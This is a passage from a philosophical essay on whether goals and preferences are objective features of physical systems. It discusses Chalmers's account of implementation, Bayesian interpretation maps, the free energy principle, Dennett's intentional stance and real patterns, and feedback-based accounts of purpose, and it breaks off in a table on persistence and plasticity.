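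Adding inputs makes the task harder, because an automaton's next state then depends on what it receives, while a clock runs the same way whatever its input. But a system that records all its inputs overcomes this difficulty. Chalmers gave the example of two devices that output zero whatever number they receive, one of which first works out whether the number is prime. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the simpler device, it meets the conditions for implementing the one that tests for primes, although it never calculates anything.

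He concluded that these automata describe a mind too crudely because they treat each state as undivided, and he proposed describing a state as a list of parts instead. Each part has to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the right transitions have to follow from every combination of parts, including combinations that never occur. A record of inputs doesn't meet these conditions. If three regions each keep their own record, the next state of the first region depends only on its own record and the new input, but the automaton's rule will usually make it depend on the other two parts as well. The record could meet the conditions only if each region copied the records of all three at every step. The system would then triple in size each time, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

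Chalmers admitted that such a system is still logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but left the details open. He also thought requiring separate regions might be too strict, since computers with virtual memory move the same item from place to place. These problems matter little for objects we are likely to meet. Searle's wall almost certainly fails the test, and so does the wired machine, which has no separate parts representing the two buttons' scores. The voltage machine passes because changing any one of its stored voltages changes its choices in the way the automaton's rule requires.

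Not everyone accepts that unrealised possibilities should count. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. Chalmers had already granted something close to this. He also mentioned a puzzle of Tim Maudlin's about consciousness. Blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of the brain makes some counterfactuals about the brain false, but it is hard to believe that it changes the person's experience. Counterfactuals are harder to leave out of an account of preference than out of an account of experience. Ann's preference for tea over coffee concerns the coffee she doesn't choose, and a record of her drinking tea every morning is consistent with a preference for tea, a preference for hot drinks or a household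 with no coffee.

### How much freedom remains

Even on Chalmers's account, a system implements many automata at once. A laptop runs several programs, and we can describe each in more or less detail. Chalmers granted that an observer may choose which automaton to talk about, but she doesn't choose whether the laptop implements it. This resembles Dennett's view of the intentional stance. Chalmers accepted that one lump of matter might have two minds, if it implemented two suitable automata. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement different complex automata simultaneously, so it might have several minds if implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. In that case, "what does this system want?" could have several correct answers, each about a different mind.

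The interpreter can also choose what to call the states. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high means "yes", the circuit computes "and". If low means "yes", the same circuit computes "or", because its output is then "yes" whenever at least one input is. Searle was right that nothing inside the circuit determines which reading is correct, but often the choice makes no difference. Suppose the circuit controls a furnace that burns when the output is high, and each input is high when one of two rooms is cold. On one reading the furnace burns only if both rooms are cold, and on the other it stays off if either room is warm, which describes the same behavior.

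The voltage machine is a more serious case, because its voltages can be read as rewards or as penalties, and both readings satisfy all of Chalmers's conditions. Both imply the same behavior if an engineer changed any voltage, but they differ on whether the machine ever gets what it wants. His conditions can establish that a machine compares scores, which rules out the wired machine, but not whether a high score is good.

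Researchers who study neural networks have run into a version of Putnam's problem. They test whether a network carries out an algorithm by mapping its internal activity to the algorithm's steps, then replacing part of that activity with what a different input would have produced and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, given fairly mild assumptions, such as that no layer of the network loses information about the input. In one experiment, they took an algorithm for completing sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story, and found mappings that matched it perfectly to language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot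 do the task. With linear mappings, which only rotate or reflect the network's activity, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, and that such a mapping would be extreme overfitting. Still, their test already involves counterfactual changes to the network's internal activity, so passing a counterfactual test means little unless something limits how an interpreter may pick out the parts, such as linearity or Chalmers's separate regions.

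### Mapping states to beliefs and goals

A system can implement an automaton without having beliefs about anything. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) asked when an interpreter may say that a machine's physical states represent beliefs. The machine changes state as it receives inputs, and an interpretation map assigns each state a set of probabilities for hypotheses about the hidden world. The interpreter also supplies a model that specifies how likely each input is under each hypothesis. The map and the model are consistent if every input changes the assigned probabilities as Bayes' rule requires.

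For hypotheses that stay fixed over time, the condition is

ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = P(s | y) ψ(h | y′).

Here ψ(h | y) is the probability the map gives hypothesis h when the machine is in state y, and φ(s | h) is the probability of input s if h is true. P(s | y) is the overall probability of s according to the beliefs in state y, and y′ is any state the machine can move to from y when it receives s.

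In an example adapted from theirs, a machine receives a series of clicks and beeps. It holds a single number, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 with each click and goes down by 1 with each beep. The two hypotheses are that the source produces clicks three-quarters of the time and that it produces beeps three-quarters of the time. If the map gives the first hypothesis a probability of 1/2 when the number is 0, a click has to raise this to 3/4, so the map must assign 3/4 to the number 1 and, by the same reasoning, 9/10 to the number 2. A beep then takes the machine back to 1 and the belief back to 3/4, as Bayes' rule requires. A map that assigned 4/5 to the number 2 would be inconsistent with this model.

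The condition therefore excludes many interpretations, and it excludes some machines altogether. If a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other on any input, even with a tiny probability, the only consistent maps give it the same beliefs in every state. This may exclude too much, since most real devices have some small chance of a fault. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for systems that follow Bayes' rule only approximately.

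But many interpretation maps are usually consistent with the same machine. If we change the model so that the two sources produce their favoured sound 90% of the time, the same counter still has a consistent interpretation, in which the number 1 represents a belief of 0.9 and 2 represents about 0.99. The machine's workings therefore don't determine how quickly it becomes convinced. Virgo and colleagues describe another machine that counts the two kinds of input separately. On one interpretation it considers every possible frequency of clicks, and on another it considers only the two sources. After twenty clicks and twenty beeps, the machine is fairly confident on the first interpretation that clicks and beeps are about equally common. On the second, it is certain that they aren't but has no idea which is more common. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the machine's internal dynamics can't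 settle which interpretation is correct, though they leave open the possibility that a designer's intentions or evolution might.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extended this approach to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly and earns rewards that depend on that state and on its actions. An interpreter may treat a machine as solving such a problem if the beliefs attributed to it change consistently and each output is the best action given those beliefs. The rewards and hidden states are part of the interpretation, so neither needs to exist physically, and the machine never observes the rewards.

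Suppose our counter presses a left button when its number is above 0 and a right button otherwise. We could say that it is looking for food, that clicks are more common when food is on the left, and that it is rewarded for choosing the side with the food. We could equally say that it is avoiding a predator, that clicks are more common when the predator is on the right, and that it is rewarded for choosing the side without the predator. Both accounts pass the test, with the same numbers for the beliefs.

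Biehl and Virgo leave the environment out of their test because a system can reason consistently from a false picture of the world. An interpreter who chooses between the two accounts by looking for food or predators nearby is assuming that the machine's beliefs are mostly true, which is Davidson's principle of charity again. That assumption is reasonable for an animal that has survived in those surroundings for years, but it doesn't follow from the machine's physics.

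### Reference frames

Biehl and Virgo also assume that someone has already separated the machine from the rest of the universe. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that agency is relative to this choice and three others. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and divide it into four properties.

The first is individuality, which requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the environment, depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, we could count a learning program's random number generator as part of the program or part of its environment. If the generator is inside the program, the program acts at random, but if it is outside, its numbers are inputs to which the program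 responds in a fixed way. By McGregor and colleagues' strict test, which only deterministic policies pass, the program is the uniquely best pursuer of some goal only if the generator is outside.

To be an agent, a system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wing flaps, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall, because the energy comes from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues draw on work by Kenton and others, who give a procedure for finding agents in a causal model, which is a diagram of which variables affect which. Whether the procedure finds an agent can depend on which variables the diagram includes. But if a diagram leaves out a variable that matters, failing to find an agent in it is poor evidence that there is none. Showing that the source of an action is relative to the choice of variables would take two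 equally complete diagrams for which the procedure gives different results.

The third property, which they call normativity, is having a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe any system as having one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees may have the goal of setting it to 20, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Separating these from meaningful goals requires a further principle, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. This is the problem of too many compatible goals, and the same reply applies because someone still has to show that no principle is better than the others.

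Finally, an agent has to be adaptive, so that what happens to it affects what it does. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule that links inputs to outputs. This looks more like an ambiguity in the word "adaptive" than a fact that varies with the observer. Once we specify the meaning, the program's behaviour determines whether it is adaptive.

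Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame, a term from physics. They offer a philosophical argument but no formal definition or proof. The comparison with physics doesn't support their view that the choices are arbitrary. On a train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, a seated passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, a simple formula converts one into the other, and some facts, such as whether two trains will collide, are the same in every frame. The passenger's velocity depends on the frame, but it isn't arbitrary, because each frame fixes its value.

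Boundaries sometimes work in the same way. If we count a blind man's cane as part of him, his actions are taps of its tip and his inputs are what the tip touches. If we leave it out, his actions are movements of his hand and his inputs are pressures on his palm. Anyone who knows how the cane works can convert one description into the other, and in both he wants to reach the door. Preferences that stayed the same under every reasonable change of boundary would be objective in the way collisions are.

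A principle for deciding which goals are meaningful is different, because it partly determines whether something counts as having a goal. Two people with different principles can disagree about whether the rock has a goal, and no formula converts one answer into the other. If there were no reason to favour either principle, that part of the frame would be arbitrary. Abel and colleagues list comparing such principles as future work, and they mention predictive power, which Dennett proposed, as one candidate.

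### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, is an attempt to get the boundary, the beliefs and the preferences from physics alone. It begins by sorting variables into external states, internal states and the boundary states between them. Some boundary states are sensory, such as those of a retina, and others are active, such as those of a muscle. The boundary states form a Markov blanket if, once we know them, the internal states tell us nothing more about the external ones:

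p(external, internal | boundary) = p(external | boundary) × p(internal | boundary).

The theory also assumes that the whole arrangement has a stationary distribution, a fixed set of probabilities for how often it is in each state. Virgo and colleagues show how to derive an interpretation map from this assumption. The average internal state and the average external state both vary with the boundary, so under suitable conditions we can match each internal state to the external state that usually accompanies it, and say that the internal state represents a belief centred on that external state. The model is then fixed by the environment's actual behaviour rather than chosen by the interpreter. This removes much of the freedom that consistency alone leaves, but it also makes it hard to describe a system whose model of its surroundings is wrong, which is why Virgo and colleagues keep the model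 separate from the environment's actual behaviour.

The theory derives preferences from the same probabilities. It calls a state surprising if the system is rarely in it, and measures the surprise of a state with probability p as −ln p. A system that persists keeps returning to its usual states, so we can describe it as avoiding surprise and treat those states as the ones it prefers. The utility of a state is then ln p. If a heated room is at 20 degrees 60% of the time, at 19 degrees 30% of the time and at 18 degrees 10% of the time, the utilities of these temperatures are about −0.5, −1.2 and −2.3.

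Very simple things have preferences by this method. A marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking spends most of its time near the bottom, so it prefers the bottom. The method requires only a boundary and a stable pattern of frequencies, not a nervous system or any part that compares outcomes. A defender could accept this and say that the marble has preferences only in a minimal sense. But the method also gives wrong answers for creatures that clearly have preferences. A prisoner spends nearly all his time in his cell, but he would rather be somewhere else. Researchers who use the theory to model decision-making usually avoid this problem by choosing the agent's preferences and writing them in as the probabilities of the outcomes it is supposed to expect, so the preferences come from the researcher rather than from how often anything happens.

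The frequencies also depend on the time span we choose. Over a year, an animal is nearly always alive, but over ten thousand years the matter in it is nearly always scattered. For quantities that vary continuously, the ranking can even depend on which variable we use. Suppose a flat droplet is equally likely to have any width from 1 to 2 millimetres. If we describe it by its width, it counts as having no preference about its size. The same droplet counts as preferring to be small if we describe it by its area, because the probability density at the smallest size is then twice the density at the largest.

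Critics also object that the theory mistakes a model for the thing modelled. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to identify which variables in a model one can ignore when predicting another, and a blanket in a model needn't be a physical edge like a membrane. An astronomer can predict a planet's path by solving equations that the planet doesn't solve. Similarly, calculating the marble's movements by treating it as avoiding surprise doesn't show that the marble represents anything or tries to avoid anything. Defenders can answer that the statistical independence a blanket describes is a real feature of the system, whoever writes the model. That seems right once someone has fixed the variables and the timescale. But a cell, the liver that contains it and the person whose liver it is may each have a blanket, so finding one doesn't settle which of them is the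 agent.

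## Whether successful prediction makes a preference real

Even if an interpreter can draw the boundary of a system anywhere and ascribe any goal to it, she could still favour the interpretations that help her predict what happens next. She can often predict what a dog will do by considering what it wants, but she learns nothing by saying that a rock wants to be a rock. Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on this difference.

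### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three strategies for predicting a chess-playing computer. Someone taking the physical stance works out the computer's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would take far too long in practice, but it works in principle, and only this stance predicts breakdowns. Someone taking the design stance assumes that each part does its job, and so can follow the program without knowing about the circuits. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the program is also good at chess, and predicts the most rational move given the aim of checkmate and the information the machine has. Even in 1971, the best programs were too complex for their designers to predict by following the code. The same person might take the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance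 to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

The basic rule in Dennett's *True Believers* is to ascribe the desires a system ought to have. For people, these start with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. The interpreter then adds desires for whatever the person believes is good for him or is the best means to his other ends. A strange or harmful desire needs a special explanation. The interpreter assumes at first that the person is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as he makes mistakes.

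Speech lets an observer ascribe much more specific desires, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But words can be more precise than the desire behind them. If a waiter asked a customer how many baked beans she wanted, any number she gave would be more exact than her desire. A precise answer to a question about preferences may therefore add some precision that the preference didn't have.

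Beliefs and desires depend on each other in this procedure, as they do in Davidson's and Lewis's. According to Dennett, the only fixed points are the creature's needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. The interpreter therefore uses a standard of what is good for the creature before she makes any predictions.

### Objective, but visible from only one stance

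Dennett claimed that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern it. On his view, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by adopting that stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Its beliefs are the ones it has on the most predictive interpretation, and the same test would determine its desires.

One objection is that everything seems to pass the test. We could suppose, for example, that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answered that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictive power. With people and animals, the stance is often the only practical way to predict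 what they will do.

This answer might make having desires depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, and who would no more need the intentional stance for us than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. Dennett replied that such Martians would still miss a real pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without seeing that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

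He also imagined a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human overhears her and predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the car's whole journey, including a collision it narrowly avoids, and can't understand how the human predicted this with so little information.

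The Martians could presumably work out from physics which other movements would have placed the same order. So the example supports the claim that the pattern exists in the world, but it doesn't show that only one set of desires describes it.

Dennett thought that complexity rules out most alternative interpretations of a system's states. A simple thermostat has so few links to the world that its states could equally be about water levels. A more complex one might have an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It might also choose its own fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. This thermostat could not control a water tank without extensive rebuilding. As we add such connections, fewer interpretations fit, until only one is left in practice, although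 others always remain possible in principle.

These additions make it harder to change what the states are about, but we can still interpret the enriched thermostat as wanting its occupants to freeze and repeatedly warming them by mistake. Dennett's rule about the desires a system ought to have would exclude this interpretation, but it predicts the same behaviour as the usual one.

### Frames of dots

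*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) develops this position and compares beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point where there may be no matter. Physicists take it seriously because it helps them represent real forces. Dennett's "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but has no such use. Dennett asks what makes such an abstract object worth calling real.

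His test case was a set of six frames, each with ten rows of ninety black or white dots. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row to form five black bars. It also added different amounts of random noise, so the bars are almost perfect in one frame, blurred in others and invisible in the last.

We can describe any frame in 900 bits with a bit map, which lists the colour of every dot. If a frame has little noise, we can describe it more briefly by stating the rule for the bars and listing the dots that break it. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits and identifying each of those dots takes 10. We could also save space by numbering every possible set of such dots and giving only the number of the set in the frame.

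| Wrong dots | Rule plus a list of exceptions | Rule plus the number of the set | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 140 bits | about 120 bits | 900 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,300 bits | about 780 bits | 900 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,550 bits | about 950 bits | 900 bits |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can think of that description. By this rule, the bars in the frame with 25% noise are real, even though a plain list of exceptions is far too long. At 50% noise, no description based on the bars is shorter than the bit map.

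Under the rule, a pattern can exist even if no one can see it. If we rewrote a noisy frame as hexadecimal digits, people would probably not notice any order, but the data would be just as compressible. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we miss. Giving a random frame a short name doesn't make it compressible, because a general system of names has to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and its longest names would need 900 bits.

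Dennett also used John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by a single rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. This rule is enough to predict the grid perfectly. Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of cells, and an observer who recognised it could guess its next move without calculating the cells. So even in a world with simple and fully known physics, describing a system by its goals can save an enormous amount of calculation.

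### A goal with exceptions

We can apply the same rule to behaviour. Dennett described a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, and said we all know which way it will go. Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 such trials, switching the cat and cheese at random, and records whether the mouse goes left or right. On its own, the record looks like a series of coin tosses and takes 1,000 bits to write down. If we also know where the cheese was, we can write that the mouse went to the cheese and list the exceptions. If the general statement takes 100 bits and there are 30 exceptions at 10 bits each, the total is 400 bits. Because this description is shorter, the pattern is real by our rule, however the mouse's brain produces it.

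But this saving doesn't show that the mouse wants cheese. We would save as much by saying that it turns towards the smell of cheese, without mentioning a goal. We could also say that it wants to avoid cheese and nearly always confuses left with right. This takes only a few more bits, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reversed rewards. A short description shows that the behaviour is regular, but we need something else to decide whether that regularity is a preference and what the preference is for.

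The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a way to tell whether an animal is pursuing a goal or only responding to a trigger. If an animal waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can explain the waving by the chemical alone. But suppose an animal responds to various sights, sounds and smells by running, swimming, climbing or killing. If these episodes have in common only that each was a way of getting food, we can't describe the pattern without mentioning food-getting. Bennett calls this the unity condition, and he thinks we may ascribe beliefs and desires only to systems that meet it.

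By this standard a thermostat has no desires, because a single trigger explains all its switching. Bennett also advised Dennett to stop speaking of a "stance", since the word suggests that we may treat anything we like as having desires. Dennett held that there is no sharp line between thermostats and systems that really represent the world. But his later rule can support Bennett's verdict, because "It opens at 21 degrees and closes at 19" is already so short that mentioning a desire would not shorten it. Bennett accepted that unity comes in degrees, so the disagreement is mostly about how to describe very simple devices.

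The unity condition also helps distinguish aims from errors. Suppose an animal snaps at flies but sometimes catches bits of bark blown past. It may want flies and mistake the bark for them, or it may want anything small and dark. Bennett suggests looking at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores all other bark, we have evidence that it wants flies. The man who puts salt in his coffee in a dim kitchen is a similar case, because he presumably never does so when he can read the label. One could still insist that he wants salt in the dark and sugar in the light, but this complicates his goal to avoid ascribing a mistake to him.

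### Desires that nobody ought to have

Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, criticised the assumption of rationality in Dennett's earlier statements of the theory. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we suppose that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to steal two cents. Desires raise a similar problem. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants the bar at the checkout, so he buys and eats it. Brown hates hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. It's hard to see why anyone ought to have either desire.

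Dennett sometimes replied that we can't coherently describe people who fall short of perfect rationality. Stich calls this the hard line and rejects it, because we describe such people all the time. He thinks the soft line is clearly better. On that view, we start from an ideally rational agent and adjust for the weaknesses we find in actual people. Stich quotes Dennett granting that people make such adjustments, but insisting that the adjustments are added to an underlying framework of norms.

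Stich's remaining objection is that the norms are obscure. Logic and decision theory don't settle whether a frog, or a man, ought to want to father as many offspring as possible, and it's unclear what we would learn from a correct answer. This is a serious problem for an account of preferences, because Dennett needs the norms to choose between interpretations that predict equally well.

Stich instead proposes that when we say someone believes something, we mean that he is in a state similar to one that would lead us to assert it. This explains why we easily understand familiar mistakes but struggle to say what the insane believe. On this account, the interpreter is the standard of comparison, so two interpreters with different minds might disagree about the same person without either making a mistake.

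Stich also doubts that predictable behaviour is enough for having beliefs and desires. Dennett admitted that we would be unsettled to discover that some people were organic puppets that Martians controlled remotely. But we could predict the puppets from the intentional stance just as well as before, so by his test they would still have beliefs and desires. Dennett could answer that the agent is the puppet together with its controller, and that predictions about the puppet alone would fail if someone blocked the signal. That seems a good answer, but it relies on facts about the mechanism that the puppet's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal.

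### Two interpreters

Two people can make money from different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the colour of the next dot by assuming the simple pattern of bars, and he expects to lose many bets because of noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he expects to lose only about 5% of his bets, but his calculations take much longer. Jones can place more bets and may become just as rich. The two men don't really disagree, because Brown's pattern is a refinement of Jones's.

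In Dennett's harder case, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella and agree about most, but not all, of her beliefs and desires. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones treats his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. If their successes balance in the long run, and neither can find a pattern in his failures that would improve his scheme, their records give no reason to prefer either interpretation.

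Dennett concluded that no deeper fact determines which interpretation describes Ella's real beliefs. Both patterns are real, and an observer may choose between them on practical grounds.

An obvious objection is that Ella's brain must have contained evidence of her decision shortly before she acted. Dennett granted this, but he replied that anyone who examines such details has left the intentional stance, and that both men knew such evidence would often exist when their predictions failed. This explains why one failure doesn't refute Jones's scheme, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what Ella wanted. Facts about her brain still count, whichever stance we take to find them. To get from underdetermination to indeterminacy, Dennett also has to argue that these facts don't decide which desires were hers.

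### Between Fodor and Rorty

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are sentences in a language of thought written in the brain, and that the noisy pattern in behaviour is real only because a cleaner pattern in the brain underlies it. In reply, Dennett scattered dots around five centres to make blurred bars, then repeatedly picked a narrow vertical slit at random and gave all its dots the colour of the majority. The bars gradually gained sharp edges. In the same way, putting desires into words may make them look more definite than the brain states behind them. The example shows that a clean pattern needn't have a clean source, but not that Fodor was wrong about the brain. Dennett himself had earlier expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct.

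Paul Churchland, an eliminativist, expected neuroscience to find a pattern that predicted so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs and desires. Dennett agreed that neuroscience would predict more, but doubted that people would switch to a description nearly as long as the bit map, which records every detail individually. Richard Rorty thought that the pattern existed only in the minds of those who saw it. Dennett answered that astrologers also see patterns everywhere, but people have become rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

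Davidson was Dennett's closest ally, but he compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Dennett thought this comparison failed in Ella's case, because switching temperature scales never changes a prediction. He called his own view mild realism and declined to say whether it was a sort of realism or instrumentalism.

### Stricter tests for patterns

Data often contain many overlapping patterns, and Dennett's rule doesn't determine which of them we need. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, offer a way to discard the redundant ones. They use conditional complexity, K(D | P), the length of the shortest program that produces data D when it can also use pattern P as an input. A pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

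K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q).

A pattern is real if it carries information about some data set and is not dispensable for that data set. A pattern Q is dispensable if a simpler pattern P already provides all the information about the data that Q does.

Suñé and Martínez give the example of a 1,200-megabyte file made of two copies of a 600-megabyte random string. Anyone who finds that one 200-megabyte part of the string occurs twice has found a real pattern. If we add 200 megabytes of noise to that part, the longer string is just as useful for reconstructing the file. An earlier definition by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross counts this longer string as real too, but Suñé and Martínez's test excludes it.

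The test works well for desires described in unnecessary detail. "The mouse goes for cheese on Mondays" is dispensable because "the mouse goes for cheese" is simpler and already covers Mondays. In Ella's case, neither interpretation is dispensable, since each helps with some actions that the other gets wrong. The mouse that avoids cheese but confuses left with right is a harder case. That description is dispensable if it is even slightly more complex than the ordinary one, but the difference is only a few bits. Suñé and Martínez note that changing the programming language shifts complexities by an amount that doesn't grow with the data. That shift is trivial for a 1,200-megabyte file but could reverse a difference of a few bits.

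Another proposal, based on the simplicity of the interpretation, says that a physical system has a pattern if a short program can translate its physical states into the states of the model, and the result matches the model closely. This seems to exclude Putnam's rock, because the translation would be little more than a list of the rock's states and the labels assigned to them. It also distinguishes the voltage machine from the wired one, because only the voltage machine stores anything that a short program could translate into scores.

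This proposal makes a stronger claim about the system than Dennett's, because it concerns the system's states as well as the usefulness of a summary. But like Chalmers's conditions, it does not determine whether a high voltage is a reward or a penalty, because the two translations are about equally short.

### Whose data and whose errors

Someone has to choose the data for each of these tests. Suñé and Martínez point out that we can make any random string real by inventing a data set that contains it twice. They therefore require data that come from the world, but leave open what qualifies. For a person, the data might be her purchases, her movements, or her movements and brain activity together. The description that best summarizes one of these data sets may summarize another poorly.

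In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, Gładziejewski (2025) argues that the brain predicts the signals that reach the senses and corrects its errors, and that this amounts to finding short descriptions of those signals. A door, for example, is a pattern that predicts what someone will see, hear and feel as she walks up to it, knocks and pushes. On this account, patterns are in the data, because she can't choose whether her signals are compressible. Her goals and limits do affect which of the possible patterns she picks out.

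Gładziejewski accepts that a brain in a vat receiving the same signals as us would find the same patterns, so its doors would be as real as ours in this sense. This is a problem if we treat other people's preferences the same way, because the brain might detect a friend who loves tea even if nothing behind the signals wanted anything. Dennett avoids this by looking for the pattern in the friend's behaviour rather than in an observer's experience of it.

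The interpreter also has to decide how much errors matter. Gładziejewski adds the length of a model to the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes, and illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110. He compares the first three models in the table and counts one bit for each wrong digit. But it takes four bits to specify which of 16 digits is wrong, so the last column counts four bits for each wrong digit instead.

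| Model | Length in bits | Wrong digits | Total at 1 bit per error | Total at 4 bits per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 | 42 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Copy the string | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Among his three models, the second is best when the penalty for errors is lower, but only ties with copying the string when the penalty is higher. The fourth model is best at both penalties. The size of the penalty and the choice of programming language affect which description is best only when rival descriptions are close. An interpreter would have to choose a very strange language to find no tendency towards cheese in the mouse's 1,000 trials.

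The case for treating desires as real is weaker when they conflict. Suppose Smith visits a shop 1,000 times and buys chocolate on 50 of them. An interpreter who tolerates errors of 5% can say that he wants to avoid the hives chocolate gives him and treat the purchases as noise. An interpreter who wants greater accuracy might notice that he nearly always buys chocolate when a bar lies beside the till, and almost never otherwise. Her description predicts his behaviour better, but it doesn't settle whether he wants the chocolate at the till or keeps giving in to an impulse he would rather not have. Both readings predict the same purchases, but a friend who wanted to respect his preferences would offer him the bar if he wants it and hide it if he is giving in to an unwanted impulse.

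## Whether counterfactual tests can detect a goal

Smith's purchases don't show whether he wants the chocolate, but the shopkeeper could learn more by locking it in a case. A man who wanted it would ask for the key, whereas a man who only gave in to an impulse at the till would probably walk on. Many philosophers and engineers have looked for goals in such facts about what a system would do if its circumstances were different.

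### Feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose so that it covers both animals and machines. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described any object by its input, the outside events that modify it, and its output, the changes it produces in its surroundings. They counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. A homing torpedo, for example, uses signals from a ship to correct errors in its course. This is negative feedback, which they thought all purposeful behaviour requires.

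A thermostat has feedback, because the room's temperature controls the furnace that heats the room. So does a foraging animal, because it turns when the smell of food grows fainter. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, but no signal measures how far it has to go. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of the theory, distinguishes feedback by the information that travels round the loop, regardless of the energy involved.

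The philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 that the definition of purpose covers too much, because almost anything that moves ends up in a definite relation to something else. A stone may roll down a hill and stop against a wall, and a clock may break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Requiring feedback excludes the stone and the clock. But Taylor thought purpose also involves a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and a feedback loop needn't include either. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, held that scientists must be able to recognise purpose from behaviour, in machines as well as in animals.

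The feedback account also leaves out some goal-directed behavior. A man may grope in the dark for matches that aren't there. His hand can never reach them, and he gets no signal of how far away they are. Similarly, a mathematician may spend her life trying to prove a claim that is false.

A defender of the account can answer that if there had been matches on the table, the man would have picked them up and stopped searching. That is probably true, but he would also have stopped if he had found a lighter or if someone had switched on the lamp. These counterfactuals fit a desire for matches, for light or for an end to the groping, so we need more of them to find out which desire he had.

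### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel discussed two signs of goal-directed behaviour that don't depend on reaching the goal on any one occasion. A system is persistent if it corrects for disturbances that would otherwise take it off course. It is plastic if it can reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes.

| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
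| Marble in a bowl | Returns to the bottom after a push | Starts from any side, but always by rolling |
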